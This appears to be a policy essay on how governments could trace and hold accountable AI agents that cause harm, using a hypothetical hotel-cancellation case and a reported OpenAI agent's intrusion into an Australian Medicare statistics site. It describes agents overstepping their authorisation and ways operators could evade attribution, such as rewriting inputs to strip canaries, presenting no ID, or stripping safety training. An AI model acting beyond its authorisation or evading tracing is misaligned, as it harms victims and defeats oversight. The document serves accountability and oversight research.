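The hotel would learn of the cancellations when guests complained, although it might at first blame a software fault. A victim can easily miss an agent that only copies data.

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into an Australian government statistics website for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from emails and text messages that the government released. OpenAI had documented the intrusion by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. It told Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site, on 10 September, 83 days after the hack.

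OpenAI emailed its warning to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, and staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

*Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, a later review led by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". It also found that the government had designed its incident procedures for malicious attacks, not for novel incidents like this one. A reporting deadline could have brought the warning weeks earlier, but the government also needed staff who would recognise its importance. The review recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting with a deadline. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the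 country also plans to create a regulator.

A reporting duty would do little for the hotel. The reseller is outside the state's reach, does not want to incriminate itself and may not know how its agent obtained the rooms.

### Tracing the agent to its operator

The hotel's records would show when the agent visited and the network address it used. The address would lead to a cloud company, which should know who rented the computers. Investigators could also ask the guests to name the seller of their rooms. If the agent had only deleted files, investigators would not have this second lead.

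*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the evidence needed to trace harm to the account behind an agent is often split between the victim and the company hosting the model. The victim sees what the agent did but not which account ran it. The company has logs linked to accounts but can't tell which of its many sessions caused the harm. Hugging Face and OpenAI were in this position in July until they compared their evidence. Investigators can already solve individual cases with platform records, payment trails and court orders, but Chocron and colleagues doubt they could do so fast enough if agents caused thousands of incidents.

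One proposed method uses a "canary", a distinctive signal that investigators plant where the agent will read it. An investigator might add a meaningless reference code to a web page, record when the agent loads the page, and ask model hosts to search their logs for the code around that time. The host that finds the code can identify the account without showing the investigator anyone else's conversations.

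In tests with operators who were not trying to hide, the researchers recovered every code that reached the model. A criminal could remove such codes by having software rewrite everything the agent reads, so the researchers also tested combinations of ordinary features, such as a conversation's topic and tone. These are harder to remove without losing information the agent needs.

| Setting | Marked sessions found, no evasion | Found when the operator knew the possible features and rewrote them | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
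|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Evasion worked best in conversations. However, in a separate test with more planted features, rewriting removed about a quarter of the names and numbers from the messages. An agent is less useful to a scammer if it loses a victim's name or bank details.

False matches are a serious problem when many people use the same host. If 10,000 conversations were active during the search, a 1.5% false-match rate would produce about 150 false matches. A stricter setting cut the rate to 0.2%, or about 20 false matches, but found only 79% of the marked conversations. Investigators could use a list of these matches to decide where to look next, but it would be poor grounds for closing an account. The tests used synthetic conversations, stored web pages and custom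 hacking exercises, so the error rates could differ in a real company's logs.

The method does not cover operators who run the model on computers they control, as the reseller does. It can cover an open-weight model used through a hosting company, because the host can log each account's requests.

### Agent identifiers

An agent could instead identify itself to the websites and services it uses. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose an ID for each instance of an AI system, roughly one user's continuing session. The ID would consist of a unique identifier and information such as the deployer's name, past incidents and safety certificates. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up that aircraft's history.

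*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and co-authors, describes how an identifier could link an action to an agent's user, developer and deployer. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that an identifier could link sub-agents to the agent that created them. If the reseller's agent had used one sub-agent to search for rooms and another to cancel bookings, investigators could have used these identifiers to trace both back to that agent.

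An ID is useful only if others can verify it. Chan and colleagues identify three attacks: altering an ID in transit, forging one, and attaching a genuine ID to the wrong agent. Encryption and digital signatures can protect against these if the recipient trusts the issuer. But someone could still lend or steal an ID, so Chan and colleagues say investigators should not treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

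The simplest way for an agent to evade the rules is to present no ID and use the website as a person would. Websites could limit visitors that fail a test of being human, but software has become better at passing these tests. In an example involving scam calls, Chan and colleagues conclude that IDs might only save investigators time, rather than enable an investigation they couldn't otherwise carry out.

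IDs also threaten privacy. Websites could use them like tracking cookies to learn about a household from the medical appointments and purchases its assistant makes. Thieves could steal the database that links IDs to people, or a government could demand it. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a national identity system for China in which an agent's owner would remain anonymous unless identified through due process. This would protect owners only if courts or other bodies were willing to refuse the government's requests.

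### Authorisation records and logs

An ID shows which agent acted but not what its owner allowed. A signed authorisation could show that. For example, the reseller might sign an instruction to book up to 30 rooms at no more than $150 each. The reseller would sign with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key could check who signed the instruction and whether anyone had changed it. If the agent delegated the work, it could sign and pass on a narrower authorisation. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, uses similar signed "mandates" for purchases.

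*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes cryptographically tying an agent's identity to existing human identifiers and recording who owns it and who delegated its authority. In the hotel case, such a record might show that the reseller authorised bookings but not cancellations. This would help establish what went wrong, although the reseller could also cite the record as evidence that it never intended the harm. An operator could evade the requirement by signing an instruction to do "whatever is necessary", or by signing through a shell company. Anyone who obtained the records would also learn people's plans and business relationships.

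Investigators also need logs of what the agent then did. For systems of several agents, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends recording the handovers between them and giving otherwise identical agents separate IDs, so investigators can tell which one acted.

A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable. Each entry includes a short code, called a hash, calculated from the entry before it. If someone alters entry 40, its hash changes and no longer matches the one in entry 41. An operator could hide the change by recalculating every later hash, so the logging software must regularly send the latest one to an outsider. The outsider can't read the log from the hash, which limits the loss of privacy, but the operator still holds a full record that thieves could steal or a court could demand. The method also can't detect an entry that was false when it was written,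 or an action that the software never recorded.

Logs help enforcement only if the enforcer can obtain them. An attorney general may need a foreign court's help to get logs from a cloud company abroad. A White House review group estimated in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer similar requests from other countries. If the company deleted its logs after 30 days, they would be gone long before an answer arrived.

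The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty, partly addresses this problem. A member country can ask another to preserve computer data for at least 60 days while it prepares a formal request. The United States also has agreements with the United Kingdom and Australia that let investigators in serious criminal cases request data directly from companies in the other country. These arrangements are mainly for crime, and the convention's hacking offences require intent. They may therefore be of little use when an agent breaks into a hotel's booking system without instructions to do so.

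### Duties on cloud and payment companies

A government that can't reach an operator may be able to reach the companies whose services the operator needs. It could require payment companies to refuse transactions from unidentified agents, or cloud companies to check who rents their computers. *How to Count AIs* (2026) likens identifying the people behind agents to the "know your customer" rules that require banks to verify their clients' identities. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of foreign customers.

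Chan and colleagues suggest starting with large financial transactions and services that let agents contact people, such as telephone networks. They would let unidentified agents keep using services, perhaps with limits on how often. Requiring services to refuse these agents could shut out people who run their own assistants. To help those people, Chan and colleagues suggest a service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which gives website owners free security certificates automatically.

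In the hotel case, the booking platform could have refused a mass cancellation by an unidentified agent. A payment company in the United States could have held the reseller's money while it investigated. Neither measure would have required a foreign government's help.

The reseller could respond by paying through a person's account, renting computers from a less strict company or buying its own. Criminals would have more reason to do this than careless businesses, so the duties would work better against carelessness than deliberate crime. The duties would also require cloud companies to hold identity documents for many innocent customers, including journalists and dissidents who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

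### Which duties survive open weights

Publishing a model's weights ends some of the developer's control but leaves other duties enforceable.

| Duty | After the developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|
| Testing a model and publishing the results | The developer can do this before publication, but the results may not apply to altered versions |
| Monitoring users and closing dangerous accounts | Possible for a company that hosts the model, but impossible for the developer when others run it |
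| Correcting a flaw | The developer can publish a new version but can't make anyone install it |
| Shutting the model down | The developer can't do this for copies on other people's computers |
| Narrow permissions, human approval and logs | The deployer can still apply all of these |
| Reporting an incident | The deployer or victim can report, but the developer may never learn of it |

Cheap alterations to models weaken the duties placed on developers. In 2023, researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. European Commission guidelines generally treat someone who alters a general-purpose model as its new provider only if the alteration uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Someone who removes a model's safeguards would use far less, so they would not take on the provider's duties.

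The rules on deployers are easier to enforce because they don't depend on who made the model. If the reseller were in Maine, the state could require it to get a person's approval before its agent cancelled a booking, whatever model it used. Rules on hosts and payment companies could reach some foreign operators too. But no rule of this kind can stop a criminal who runs a model on his own computer and attacks a system that doesn't require identification.

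A government could instead ban developers from publishing especially dangerous models. The ban would have to apply before a model is published, and it would also deny the model to legitimate users, including security teams like Hugging Face's. Models published in other countries would still be available online.

### Proving a breach and collecting a penalty

After investigators identify the reseller, they still have to show that it broke a duty. Hacking offences generally require intent, and the reseller never told its agent to break in. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government will examine options for a "failure to prevent" offence as one solution.

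The UK's Bribery Act already contains an offence of this type. A company can be guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. A similar offence covering AI agents could require the reseller to show that it had restricted its agent sensibly. Prosecutors would no longer have to prove that anyone intended the cancellations.

Open weights can help with this step. If investigators obtain the reseller's exact version of the model, along with its software and instructions, they can run the agent repeatedly and see how often it cancels other people's bookings. With a private model, they would need the developer's cooperation. The reseller could prevent these tests by deleting its altered version.

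Winning a case may still achieve little, because courts generally refuse to collect another country's fines and the reseller may have no property in the United States. An order freezing money that an American payment company owes the reseller would probably work better. An office that would have to spend $100,000 to investigate a $40,000 loss might reasonably decline the case, unless it could combine complaints from many hotels.

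### Britain's call for action and international cooperation

On 12 October 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, called for a stronger response to agents that act beyond their instructions (Collins, 2026, *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*). In his statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) said the government was planning how to respond when agents cause serious harm. It would need to find out quickly what had gone wrong, contain the danger and support the victims.

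Narayan also said the government was considering how its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before the House of Lords, could help identify and report near misses. The bill covers essential services such as health, energy and drinking water, so it would not obviously help a hotel. The announcement promised plans and further proposals but created no new duties for developers.

In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said that openly distributed models make it impossible for a country to be "an isolated island". Britain will make AI a central focus of its G20 presidency in 2027, and AISI will help develop a shared understanding of technical standards. Common standards for agent IDs and logs would help investigators read evidence from abroad. But investigators would still need an agreement requiring other governments to hand it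 over, including when nobody had committed a crime.

### The enforcers' staff and powers

Narayan compared the present situation to Britain's early factory laws, which achieved little until Parliament created an inspectorate in 1833. It began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Today's AI bodies are larger, but most lack an inspector's powers.

| Body | Staff or budget | Access to evidence | Power to act |
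|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, United States | Congress gave its predecessor up to $10 million in 2024 | Models that developers agree to share | Cannot fine a developer or stop a release |
| EU AI Office | The Commission planned more than 140 staff in 2024, for all the office's work | Can demand information and evaluate models | The Commission can impose fines and restrict or recall models |
| Cal OES, California | SB 53 sets no staffing level or budget | Reports and risk summaries from developers | Cannot impose penalties; the attorney general must sue |
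| AISI, United Kingdom | More than 100 technical specialists in October 2026 | Models that developers agree to share | Cannot fine a developer or stop a release |

The figures are not directly comparable, because the EU AI Office's staff also includes lawyers and policy experts, and its work includes promoting AI. Still, they show that expertise and legal power are often held by different bodies. AISI has enough specialists to test frontier models, but eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) describes the testing as voluntary. A regulator with a legal right of access would not have to negotiate for it, whereas Narayan told Parliament that the government had worked with developers and the United States to keep AISI's access to models before release.

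None of these bodies exists mainly to investigate harm to a small business. The hotel would depend on its state attorney general and perhaps the police, who may have no AI specialists. A national body could help by analysing logs for local investigators, much as forensic laboratories serve many police forces.

Hiring more staff might not be enough to keep up with the number of incidents. Chocron and colleagues cite NIST's work on the public catalogue of software flaws. NIST analysed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but its backlog still grew and it began giving priority to the riskiest flaws. An agency that received reports about agents would probably also have to handle the most serious ones first, ahead of cases such as a hotel losing bookings.

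### Auditors paid by the companies

Private auditors, on whom the White House accord relies, could supply some of the missing staff, but they have reason to please the companies that pay them. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt, and Enron collapsed in 2001.

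Congress responded in 2002 by restricting the other services that auditors can sell to their clients and creating a public body to inspect audits of listed companies. Its inspectors found that 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion. They chose many of those audits because they were risky, so the rate for all audits was probably lower. The result still suggests that public supervision exposes poor auditing but does not eliminate it.

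An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides more direct evidence about who should pay. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their emissions. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the central fund.

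A company can also pass a security audit and still be easy to attack. In September 2013, an outside assessor certified that the retailer Target met the payment card industry's security standard. Two months later, attackers began stealing details of about 40 million customers' cards.

The Gujarat results support assigning frontier developers auditors from an approved list, paying the auditors from a fund that all developers contribute to, and having government specialists repeat some of the auditors' tests. A small agency could then check far more than its staff could alone. This would work for OpenAI or Google, which a regulator can identify and charge, but not for the reseller that emptied the hotel's rooms, which would never have hired an auditor.
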